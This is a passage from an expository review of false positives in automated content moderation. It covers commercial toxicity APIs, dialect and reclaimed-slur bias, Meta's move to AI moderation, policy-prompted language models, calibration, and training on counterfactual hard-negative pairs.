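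The word lists are also noisy. "Steel", "penguin" and "cat" are among the words that contributed most to missed hate, probably because they appeared in only a few texts. The list for Google's false alarms includes "tax", "weapon", "Mormon" and "Hindu", which fall under Google's topic categories for finance, weapons and religion and are not insults.

### Sorting the mistakes by hand

Two of the researchers then read a random 5% of the mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain (928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives) and sorted them using categories from earlier studies, including HateCheck. The table shows the percentage of each service's false positives in each main category.

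| Kind of text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Description of a hateful topic or event | 16 | 35 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Slur used without hate | 16 | 5 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| Counter-speech | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Dialect | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Negation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
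| Hateful, according to the researchers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| Researcher unsure | 10 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 11 |

These figures depend on how common each kind of text is in the two collections, so they don't show how likely a service is to flag a given kind. In 2020, Perspective flagged nearly all of HateCheck's negated hate, but negation accounts for only 5% of its false alarms here. Sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" are probably rare in both collections.

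The researchers judged 13% of Perspective's false alarms to be hateful, so Perspective was arguably right to flag them. They also found that 7% to 12% of the supposedly missed hate, depending on the service, wasn't hateful. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses. Another 8% to 15% referred to the target in a way the service seemed not to recognise, such as by a misspelt slur.

The hand-sorting can't independently confirm the word attributions, because the researchers used the attributions to sort the texts. For instance, if a neutral sentence had only its identity word highlighted, they recorded it as a false alarm caused by mentioning a group. Agreement between the two researchers was moderate (Cohen's kappa of about 0.6), even after they left out texts that either was unsure about. After the first 30% of the sample, only one of them read each text. Sorting the texts without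 the highlights and adding the attributions later would have been a better check.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services depend too heavily on identity words. The swaps support this well for LGBTQ terms, especially "gay". The evidence for other groups is weaker because it comes mainly from the attributions and from error rates that could have other causes. The audit also didn't match harmful texts with benign counterparts, so it can't show how often a service would label both texts in a pair correctly. The researchers considered making swaps that would keep a sentence hateful but judged this too demanding.

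### Dialect

A classifier can also learn to treat a dialect as a sign of harm. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap, Dallas Card and colleagues found that features of African American English were associated with hate labels in the data used to train classifiers. A classifier trained on such data could flag harmless posts because of their grammar or spelling.

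Testing for this requires a different kind of pair, in which both texts mean the same thing and should get the same label. For example, "He be working late on Fridays" is African American English for "He usually works late on Fridays". A classifier that scores the first higher is reacting to dialect. Like the identity swaps, these pairs isolate one feature, although changing the dialect usually changes several words.

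Later work found the problem in commercial services too. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* lists African American English among the kinds of language that Perspective flags too often. In the 2024 audit, dialect accounted for 1% to 7% of false alarms. Whether that shows bias depends on how much of the benign text was in dialect. If 5% of a service's false alarms are in dialect, there is no bias if 5% of the benign texts are too, but if only 1% are, the service flags them at five times the average rate. The audit doesn't measure that share, so its figures show that the services flagged some harmless dialect, but not that they flagged it more often than other harmless text.

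The bias could come from the people who labelled Perspective's training data, their instructions or the texts they saw. The cause is hard to establish from outside because Google's Jigsaw unit did not fully document any of these. The bias has also spread beyond moderation. Google and DeepMind reported using Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and filtering of this kind removes a disproportionate amount of African American English.

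Perspective's scores also differed between languages. In 2021, it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A classifier that depends on familiar words will miss insults it hasn't learned, even those that are obvious to speakers of the language.

### What has happened to the five services

The audit describes the services as they were in 2024, and since then companies have replaced or begun to retire three of the five.

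OpenAI shut down its text-moderation models in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced their replacement, which is based on GPT-4o and accepts both text and images. OpenAI acknowledges in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) that the new model may still be biased towards certain groups. To reduce this bias, OpenAI added artificial sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" to the training data. The sentence counts as hateful if the subject is a group such as Latinos, but safe if it is an object such as a "black blanket".

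In an earlier version of the model, 69,000 artificial examples raised average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Average precision measures how well the model ranks hateful texts above others, not how many harmless remarks about Latinos it flags. The blanket sentences can teach a model that "black" isn't always about race, but they don't train it on benign sentences about people.

Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will retire it on 15 March 2027 in favour of Azure AI Content Safety. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the new service grades severity at several levels and works in many languages, whereas the old one's classifiers gave yes-or-no results and supported only English. The audit's error rates should not be assumed to apply to either company's replacement.

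Amazon and Google still offer their services. Amazon has closed three Comprehend features to new customers, including one that screens chatbot prompts, but toxicity detection isn't one of them, and AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* says the other features are unaffected. Google has added a second model that also rates the severity of some categories. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language V2 API*, customers who don't choose a model still get the first one, which returns only a confidence score.

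Perspective closes at the end of December 2026, and Jigsaw isn't offering customers direct help in moving to another service. Researchers will no longer be able to check old results, which was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers used a later version to rescore the same texts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

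A false-positive rate for Perspective therefore means little without a date. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* publishes a record of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. People will be able to use those scores to compare new classifiers with Perspective on existing tests, but they won't be able to get Perspective's scores for new hard-negative pairs.

### Meta's automated moderation

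Large platforms mostly run their own moderation systems. In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would move much of its moderation from people to language models and rely less on outside moderators, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports. By June, language models handled about half of the review requests that had gone to people, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year.

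Meta says that in its tests the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers when they act on posts, and find 10% more actual violations. If both figures are right, the new systems reduce over-flagging and under-flagging together, which changing a threshold can't do.

But the figures are relative, and Meta's statement doesn't give the error rates behind them. If people wrongly removed 100 posts, the systems would wrongly remove 87. Those 87 could still include more counter-speech or more posts in Hindi than the 100 did, which would make the results worse for some groups of users.

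Several Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that the company's moderation systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They also said that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* passage describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

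The employees see cases that Meta's averages could hide, but they may also hear mostly about failures, and job cuts give them a reason to be critical. Meta has a financial reason to present the change as a success. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the *Financial Times* reported that the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost was the motive. Separate error rates for each language and type of post would help resolve the disagreement.

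Several public mistakes followed in the autumn. In one, on 17 October, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta executive first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts and had wrongly taken the account down. Under either explanation, the account's activity triggered the suspension, not the wording of its posts.

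In Brazil, President Lula's re-election campaign complained that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of his posts. It also complained that Meta's automatic translation had changed a comment about his opponent from "Flávio, future prisoner!!" to "Flávio future president!!" The mistranslation was not a moderation error. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. Brazil's electoral prosecutors doubted this, because the errors varied by candidate.

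Meta also said that automation had wrongly taken down the page of a candidate for the US Senate in Florida. In July, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's systems were also deleting ordinary users' accounts by mistake and that another AI system often handled the appeal.

These cases show that Meta's automated systems make serious mistakes, but not that keywords caused them. For No Kings, Meta's own account suggests a different cause. The cases also don't show how common such mistakes are, since protest movements and presidents can get a wrongful restriction into the news far more easily than most people.

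Wallace cites an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, calls for regular audits based on actual performance. To test whether Meta's system relies on keywords, such an audit could take posts that Meta removed and later restored, change one word at a time and see whether the system still removes them.

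## Do language models given a written policy do better?

A platform moderates by prompt when it sends a language model its written rules and a post, and asks whether the post breaks them. The rules for a gardening forum might be "Remove posts that insult another member. Keep posts that quote an insult to complain about it." If a member then writes "He called me an idiot for pruning in June", a model that applies the second rule will keep the post, although it contains "idiot". If the forum later bans quoted insults too, it can change the prompt, whereas a classifier trained on labelled posts would need new labels and more training.

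Real policies are much longer. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. A policy of that length can state the distinction behind many hard-negative pairs, such as the difference between quoting abuse and endorsing it, but the model still has to apply the policy.

### Following the rule in the prompt

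Zhang and colleagues gave models the same text under separate rules about wording, intent and instructions for causing harm. The models often confused the intent and instructions rules, but seemed better at separating wording from intent. On news comments where the wording and intent rules called for different answers, GPT-5.2 got both answers right 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72%.

A simple strategy could produce the same result. Few of the comments broke the intent rule, so most of the comments on which the two rules disagreed probably had crude wording but no harmful intent. A model that always flagged under the wording rule and never flagged under the intent rule would get nearly all of those right. It would fail whenever the two rules called for the same answer, and the models did much worse on those comments. GPT-5.2 got both answers right 46% of the time and Gemini 39%.

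The wording rule exempted mild, joking or quoted words unless they were severe, repeated or dominant. The published accuracy figures imply that each of the four models tested flagged at least 37% of the comments that complied with this rule. Under the intent rule, GPT-5.2 caught only 33% of the violations and Gemini 25%. The models therefore did respond to the rule they were given, which a word filter could not do, but they seem to have been influenced more by its subject than by its exceptions. Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements, since pairs of human annotators agreed on the wording rule only 70% of the time on average.

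Models also have difficulty with policies that permit insults. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 2,000 texts under four sets of rules. The rules for shopping reviews banned all insults, while those for live esports chat allowed most of them. GPT-4.1's precision was 72% under the shopping rules and 51% under the esports rules. The researchers suggest that offensive-sounding words led models to ignore the permission.

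That may be right, but precision also falls when violations become rarer. A model that flags 90% of forbidden texts and 20% of permitted ones has a precision of 82% if half the texts are forbidden and 60% if a quarter are. Insults were the most common violation in the collection, so allowing most of them would have left fewer violations. The share of permitted insults that each model flagged would be better evidence.

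The same definition of hate can make one model stricter and another more lenient. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, ran HateCheck with seven definitions on two small models from 2024. Llama 3 8B's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, but its false-positive rate ranged from 32% with a definition based on Reddit's policy to 47% with one based on Croatian criminal law. The Croatian definition had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5 7B, giving it its lowest false-positive rate (21%) and its highest false-negative rate (18%). A platform therefore can't tell whether a rule will make its model stricter without testing the rule on that model.

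Llama did poorly on counter-speech that quotes hate, whichever definition it was given. Under the most basic definition, it correctly passed 3% of this counter-speech, and under the Reddit definition it passed 34%. Even under a definition that expressly excluded references to hate speech, it passed only 22%.

### Detailed rules on real posts

HateCheck's sentences are short and artificial. Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts with text, images or both. Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's published definitions, and a third settled most disagreements.

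| Group of 1,000 posts | How the researchers chose them | Harmful, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | From posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | The unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified news, science, government and other organisations | 0% |

A third of the near-moderated posts weren't negatives, so they are not a ready supply of hard negatives. Bluesky's automatic system checks images against fixed thresholds and leaves rudeness, intolerance and threats to human moderators, so a missing label is weak evidence that a post is harmless.

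With the full policy in its prompt, Gemini 3.5 flagged about 38% of the near-moderated posts. According to the annotators' labels, four-fifths of those flags were correct and the false-positive rate was about 12%. Treating all these posts as benign because they lacked moderation labels would have put the false-positive rate at about 38%.

The researchers varied the prompt to see what each part of a policy contributes. The shortest version, at 242 words, only described the categories of harm. Longer versions added the reasons behind the policy, the detailed rules and exceptions, or both. Because Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' internal rules, they had Claude Sonnet draft many of the detailed rules from documentation for the image classifier that Bluesky uses.

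Without the detailed rules, the models flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. Adding the rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. This doesn't prove that the rules helped the models read posts better, because when harmful posts are rare and a model flags too many posts, raising its threshold can also improve F1. Reporting how many harmful and how many benign near-moderated posts the models flagged with each version of the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

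The table shows results on random posts with the full policy.

| System | Harmful posts caught | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 62% | 44% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |

All four models caught far more of the harmful posts than Bluesky's system. Their ranking is less certain, because the random sample had only 27 harmful posts and each one changes the share caught by almost four percentage points. The comparison with Bluesky also favours the models somewhat, since they and the annotators used the same published definitions, while Bluesky's moderators may follow different ones.

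None of the four models flagged any of the safe posts, but those are easy to recognize as benign. The reported figures imply that the models flagged roughly 1% to 4% of the benign random posts and 12% to 18% of the benign near-moderated ones. The models therefore wrongly flag posts that resemble harmful ones several times as often as ordinary posts, even when they have the whole policy.

Showing a model earlier moderation decisions worked about as well as giving it rules. With ten typical examples of each category, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, but labelling the posts cost 2.7 times as much as using rules. With examples, Gemma 4 caught 92% of the harmful random posts, up from 67% with rules, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 42% to 31%.

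A written policy also leaves room for interpretation. Gemma 4 sometimes labeled a post rude when Qwen3.5 labeled it safe. In these cases, Gemma tended to cite the policy's definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time, so a more accurate reading of the policy wouldn't settle many of them.

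Guard models did worse than general models on these posts. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, flagged 15% of the safe posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy reduced this to 4%, but Llama 4, the general model it is based on, flagged only 2% with the same policy. Shieldstral, a guard model built to accept new policies, caught 96% of the harmful random posts but flagged 34% of all random posts. A platform that used it as a first filter would send about a third of its posts to reviewers.

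### False alarms, misses and confidence

Models differ in how readily they flag text, even without detailed platform rules. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven existing tests. The general-purpose models all received the same short instruction to flag or not flag each text, but not the policies behind the individual tests.

| Model | Accuracy | Benign texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
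|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 85% | 8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 68% | 10% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 27% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86% | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86% | 19% | 9% |

Qwen and GPT-5.4 mini have almost the same accuracy, but Qwen flags about twice as many benign texts, while GPT-5.4 mini misses about twice as many harmful ones.

Individual mistakes can look like evidence of a keyword shortcut. OLMo, for example, passed "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. Llama flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents, but it also flagged most benign texts of all kinds, so this mistake is weak evidence of how it treats words connected with being gay. A version of Llama with extra reasoning training flagged only 17% of benign texts and missed 21% of harmful ones, so the over-flagging was not a fixed property of the underlying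 model.

Some of the errors came from the format of the question. Hu's prompt offered "(A)" for flagging a text and "(B)" for passing it. In a smaller check, swapping the letters reversed the balance between false flags and misses in four of 12 combinations of model and test, all involving Gemma or OLMo. OLMo's many misses may therefore be partly due to a bias toward one letter.

Hu also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Expected calibration error groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bands more weight:

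ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

The six general models for which Hu reports detailed results scored between 0.13 and 0.37, where zero is perfect, and all were overconfident. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of a model's odds by a number T chosen using labelled examples. Hu's best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9. Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, whose logarithm is about 4.6. Dividing that by 2.7 lowers the confidence to 85%, and dividing it by 9 lowers it to 62%.

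Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any decisions. Confidence above 50% stays above 50%, and the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same. A model that flags every quotation of a slur will still flag them all, but its confidence will match its accuracy more closely.

How a model ranks texts by confidence matters if a platform sends uncertain cases to people. When Hu set aside the half of the texts each model was least confident about, Gemma's error rate fell from 17% to 8%. OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%, because it was often confident when it was wrong.

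### The word "you"

The newest models in these studies are sensitive to the word "you", which no filter would list. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used Claude Haiku 5.5 to label 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already judged. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said so. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater, compared with the majority of the others, flagged 6% and 10%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a rise similar to Haiku's on a sample of the comments.

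A low threshold can't fully explain this. Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, while the crowd judged only 7.6% toxic. But when Yue and Vance asked Haiku for scores from 0 to 100 and set the threshold to flag about as many comments as the crowd had, it was still five times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment with four or more of these words as one with none. The other six models tested were three to five times as likely to do so.

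Yue and Vance then changed only the pronouns. The table shows how often Haiku flagged comments that fewer than 20% of raters considered toxic.

| Change | Kind of comment | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" to "they" | Reply to a reply, or deeper | 28.4% | 19.5% |
| "You" to "they" | First comment in a thread | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| "They" to "you" | Reply to a reply, or deeper | 9.8% | 14.6% |
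| "They" to "you" | First comment in a thread | 17.0% | 22.1% |

These edits show that the pronoun itself affects the decision. It is less clear whether every resulting flag is a mistake. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but many people would consider it an insult, and changing "you" to "they" means it no longer insults the person the writer is replying to. Other flags can't be defended this way. For example, Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but passed the same sentence with "they".

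Haiku seems to respond to whether the writer is addressing someone, not just to the word "you", and to give this too much weight as a sign of hostility. Removing "you" lowered the flag rate by 8.9 percentage points in deeper replies and 2.9 in first comments, although both contained about two such words on average. In a deep reply, "you" usually means the person being answered.

A model with this habit could score higher on hard-negative pairs if "you" appeared mainly in the harmful texts, so the benign texts should include sentences such as "You should check your tyres".

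The bias can also distort research. Commenters address each other more often deep in a thread. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that began a thread contained "you" or a related word, compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. The share of comments Haiku labeled toxic rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the share the crowd labeled toxic fell by 0.12 points.

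Better instructions didn't help. On a sample of the comments, Yue and Vance measured a gap of 1.24 percentage points per level between Haiku's trend and the crowd's. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself widened the gap to 1.50, and letting it reason at length widened it to 2.07. Adding eight labelled examples to the prompt slightly improved Haiku's overall agreement with the crowd but widened the gap by 0.29. A platform that chose its prompt by overall agreement would have picked one that made this bias worse.

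Haiku also over-flagged "you" on Reddit, on the social network Gab and on Wikipedia's discussion pages, even when the prompt asked about the specific kind of abuse that people had labelled there. In conversations between people and chatbots, such words made almost no difference, so a test on those conversations could easily miss the bias.

### Reclaimed slurs

When a post uses a reclaimed slur, its words may not contain enough information for anyone to judge it. The audit by Chance and Chang tested four general language models, four moderation models and Perspective on 100 posts for each of three slurs: the N-word, a homophobic slur and "bitch".

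The posts and labels come from Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. Members of the communities each slur targets judged whether a post used the slur with pride, as a sign of friendship, or neither. Chance and Chang combined the first two answers as "reclaimed", treated the third as derogatory, and used the majority view for each post. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed.

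No system agreed closely with the majority. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the N-word, where only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04.

The audit treats the N-word results as evidence that the systems serve Black users worst. That may be true, but the labels for the N-word were also the least reliable. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 for posts with the N-word, 0.15 for the homophobic slur and 0.21 for "bitch". A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives a rough idea of how closely the average ratings of two panels would correlate, where r is the agreement between individuals and k is the number of people on each panel:

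panel agreement = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With six people on each panel, this gives 0.28 for the N-word and 0.61 for "bitch". Even a second panel from the same community would often disagree with the first about the N-word, so a low kappa for that word is weak evidence of how well a model understands the posts. Chance and colleagues argue that such disagreement reflects different experiences within a community, and that no small group can supply the one correct answer.

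The annotators and language models also received different instructions. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the targeted group. The models' basic prompt didn't mention this, so a model could reasonably read an ambiguous post as an attack by an outsider. A second prompt added this assumption and definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. It improved F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3.1 and for a model trained on the WildChat collection of chatbot conversations. Because the prompt added both at once, the gains can't be credited to the definitions alone.

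The models' explanations changed more consistently than their decisions. With the second prompt, the explanations repeated words from the definitions, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", regardless of which slur a post contained. "Reclamatory", a term from the prompt, even became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a use was derogatory. So an explanation that repeats the policy's wording is poor evidence that the model has applied the policy.

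WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so its answers were useless for telling the two apart. This is a good reason not to use WildGuard on social media, but it is little evidence of how the model handles chatbot prompts. Its developers built it mainly to judge what people ask chatbots, and these posts weren't requests.

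ShieldGemma made the largest gain, the rise in F1 from 0.45 to 0.64 that followed a note in its policy permitting reclaimed language. Without the note, the policy names racial slurs among the things it prohibits. F1 is easy to raise on this test, because most of the posts are reclaimed uses. A program that passed every post would find all of them and be right 59% of the time:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 1 ÷ (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74

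That is better than ShieldGemma's result with the note. ShieldGemma had been flagging too many reclaimed uses, so lowering all its scores was enough to improve F1, as raising the threshold would have been.

The results for individual slurs support this explanation. For posts with the N-word, the note lowered scores by almost the same amount for reclaimed uses (0.15 on average) and derogatory ones (0.13), yet F1 rose by 0.29. For posts with "bitch", scores fell slightly more for derogatory uses than for reclaimed ones, the opposite of what the note was meant to achieve. The note probably helped ShieldGemma tell the uses apart only for the homophobic slur, if at all. The lower scores also made ShieldGemma more likely to pass real abuse.

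The general models in the audit, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, are old by late 2026 standards, so its figures shouldn't be applied to current frontier models. Wang and Song's 2026 models did much better on HateCheck as a whole, although reclaimed slurs still caused false alarms in at least one of them.

A fairer test of newer models would give them information about each post's writer. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would report each post if the writer belonged to the group, and whether they would if the writer didn't. Where the majority answer differed, the post could be used as two test items with identical text, including the slur, but different correct labels. A model could get both right only by using the information about the writer.

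## Does training on pairs stop a classifier from following keywords?

A classifier learns a keyword shortcut when a word predicts the label in its training data. Developers can weaken the shortcut by adding copies of the training texts, edited so that each copy has the opposite label from its original. This method is called counterfactual augmentation. Suppose a platform trains a classifier on 1,000 harmful posts and 1,000 benign ones. The word "pickers" appears in 90 of the harmful posts, including "Fruit pickers steal from the shops in town", but in only 10 of the benign ones. Editors then write an opposite-label copy of every post, which doubles the training data and keeps it half harmful.

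| Training data | Harmful posts with "pickers" | Benign posts with "pickers" | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| With twins that all keep the word | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| With twins, but the new benign posts drop the word | 100 | 10 | 91% |

An editor who keeps the word "pickers" might write "Two fruit pickers stole from a shop in town on Friday." If every twin keeps the word, half of the posts containing it are harmful, the same share as in the whole training set. The word no longer helps to predict the label, so the classifier has to use other words or the way the words fit together.

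An editor can also make the post benign by changing its target, as in "Seagulls steal from the shops in town." A twin neutralises only the words that the editor leaves in place, so this one does not correct the count for "pickers", which becomes slightly better evidence of harm than before.

Adding unrelated benign texts that contain the keyword, as Dixon and colleagues did with Wikipedia passages, also balances how often the word appears in harmful and benign examples. But an encyclopedia passage differs from an insult in many other ways, and a classifier can learn those differences instead of intent. Hard-negative pairs leave fewer such differences to learn because the two texts are closely matched.

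### Sexism and hate speech

For *Call me sexist, but* (2020), Samory, Sen and colleagues paid crowd workers to make sexist tweets and survey statements non-sexist with as few changes as possible. In one example, the claim that women are usually not as smart as men becomes the claim that they are usually not as tall. The workers produced about 2,250 edits of 1,300 texts. Annotators judged 2.3% of the edits still sexist, and the researchers discarded them.

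A lexical baseline trained on the original tweets had a macro-F1 of about 90 out of 100 on other original tweets. When edited tweets replaced the non-sexist half of the test, its score fell below 70. The researchers then replaced half of the non-sexist training tweets with edits, keeping the amount of training data the same. Scores on the tests with edited tweets held steady or rose, and scores on the original tweets didn't fall.

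The gain was small on a different kind of text. The researchers collected 764 statements from psychologists' questionnaires about attitudes to men and women. These statements are more neutral in tone than tweets. BERT trained on a mixture of sources scored 60 on them when its training data had no edits and 63 when it did. The mixture included questionnaire statements, so the test wasn't entirely new to the model.

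The weights in the lexical baseline show what the edits changed. A positive weight counts as evidence of sexism and a negative one as evidence against it.

| Word | Weight without edits | Weight with edits |
|---|---|---|
| "girl" | 2.94 | 3.28 |
| "women" | below 1.80 | 3.19 |
| "man" | 2.05 | 2.80 |
| "people" | −1.11 | −1.77 |

The edits made gendered words stronger evidence of sexism, probably because workers often replaced them with neutral ones, as in the seagull example. They also weakened an accidental shortcut based on "Kat", the name of a television host. Her name had been one of the five strongest signs that a tweet was not sexist, because viewers' attacks on her were abusive but often not sexist. With the edits, it dropped out of the top five.

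If a classifier gives gendered words more weight, it should wrongly flag more of the harmless posts that contain them. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) found that this happened in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. They trained sexism classifiers on the data from the earlier study and hate-speech classifiers on Dynahate. Twins made up a quarter of the sexism training data and half of the hate-speech training data. They then tested the classifiers on tweets from other collections. Every test tweet mentioned gender or an identity group.

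| Classifier | Benign tweets flagged, without twins | Benign tweets flagged, with twins | Harmful tweets missed, without twins | Harmful tweets missed, with twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, lexical baseline | 19% | 29% | 71% | 56% |
| Hate speech, BERT | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, lexical baseline | 12% | 31% | 93% | 53% |

Macro-F1 rose in all four cases, so training on the twins improved overall performance on new data, though it also increased over-flagging. The original classifiers missed so many harmful tweets that a lower threshold could have caused part of both changes. Comparing AUC with and without twins would show how much better the classifiers had become at ranking tweets.

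Results on HateCheck were similar, with one exception. The BERT sexism classifier's false-positive rate rose from 32% to 49% on the posts about women, and both lexical baselines also flagged more benign posts. But the BERT hate-speech classifier improved, flagging 8% of benign posts instead of 24% and missing 13% of hateful posts instead of 35%.

Many of the posts the classifier began to classify correctly praised a group, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues note that 55% of the edits in the hate-speech data changed emotional words, the same kind of edit that turns hate into praise in HateCheck. The edited training posts therefore resembled part of the test. On the tweets, where benign posts take more varied forms, the same classifier wrongly flagged benign posts more often than before.

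The researchers also separated edits that changed a gendered or identity word from more general edits, such as adding a negation. On HateCheck, classifiers trained only on the first kind flagged the most benign posts. Training on a mixture of both kinds reduced over-flagging without lowering F1. That fits the word counts, because an editor who adds "not" usually leaves the group's name in the post.

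### Learning from near misses

Some methods look for near misses among existing posts, so nobody has to write twins. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* uses a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, which makes it possible to measure the distance between two texts. Training moves a hateful post closer to a written statement of what it implies, and further from a benign post that resembles it. For "When will fruit pickers stop stealing?", the implied statement might be "Fruit pickers are thieves." Training reduces this quantity:

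loss = max(0, distance to implied statement − distance to benign post + margin)

Suppose the implied statement is at a distance of 0.20 and the margin is 0.30. A benign post at 0.80 gives a loss of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. One at 0.35 gives a loss of 0.15, and training pushes it away until it reaches 0.50. The method picks the closest benign post between 0.20 and 0.50, called a semi-hard negative. It skips any benign post closer than 0.20, although some of those may be the best hard negatives.

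The researchers trained BERT and HateBERT on Latent Hatred or Social Bias Frames, then tested each model on datasets it had not been trained on. Across the eight combinations of model, training data and test data, macro-F1 averaged 3.5 points higher than with ordinary training. HateBERT trained on Latent Hatred made the largest gain, from 58.8 to 65.0 on Social Bias Frames.

Most of this gain seems to have come from the implied statements, which people had written, and probably little came from the semi-hard negatives. In a second version, the researchers kept the semi-hard negatives but replaced the implied statements with copies of the posts that used synonyms. The average gain then fell to about half a point.

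One reason may be that the model was trained on only eight posts at a time and each negative had to come from those eight, which will rarely include anything like a matched pair. The researchers describe the gains over earlier contrastive methods as modest and inconsistent, and some errors were still based on shared words. For example, the model placed "Rats are disgusting" close to a post about "immigrant rats".

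### Editing only the harmful words

Another approach edits only the words that break the rule. *Disarming Strategic Text* (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step method from Microsoft. The method first uses the consensus of several language models to identify which words in a text cause the violation. A model then rewrites those words to comply with the policy. Finally, a model classifies the new text, and the method keeps it only if the label has changed.

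The banned advertisement "Our herbal tea cures diabetes. Order today for free delivery." might be paired with the edited version "Our herbal tea tastes of lemon. Order today for free delivery." If many banned advertisements mention herbal tea or free delivery, pairs like this stop those phrases from predicting a violation. But "cures diabetes" still appears only in the banned version, so a classifier trained on such pairs could wrongly flag "No herbal tea cures diabetes, whatever the label says."

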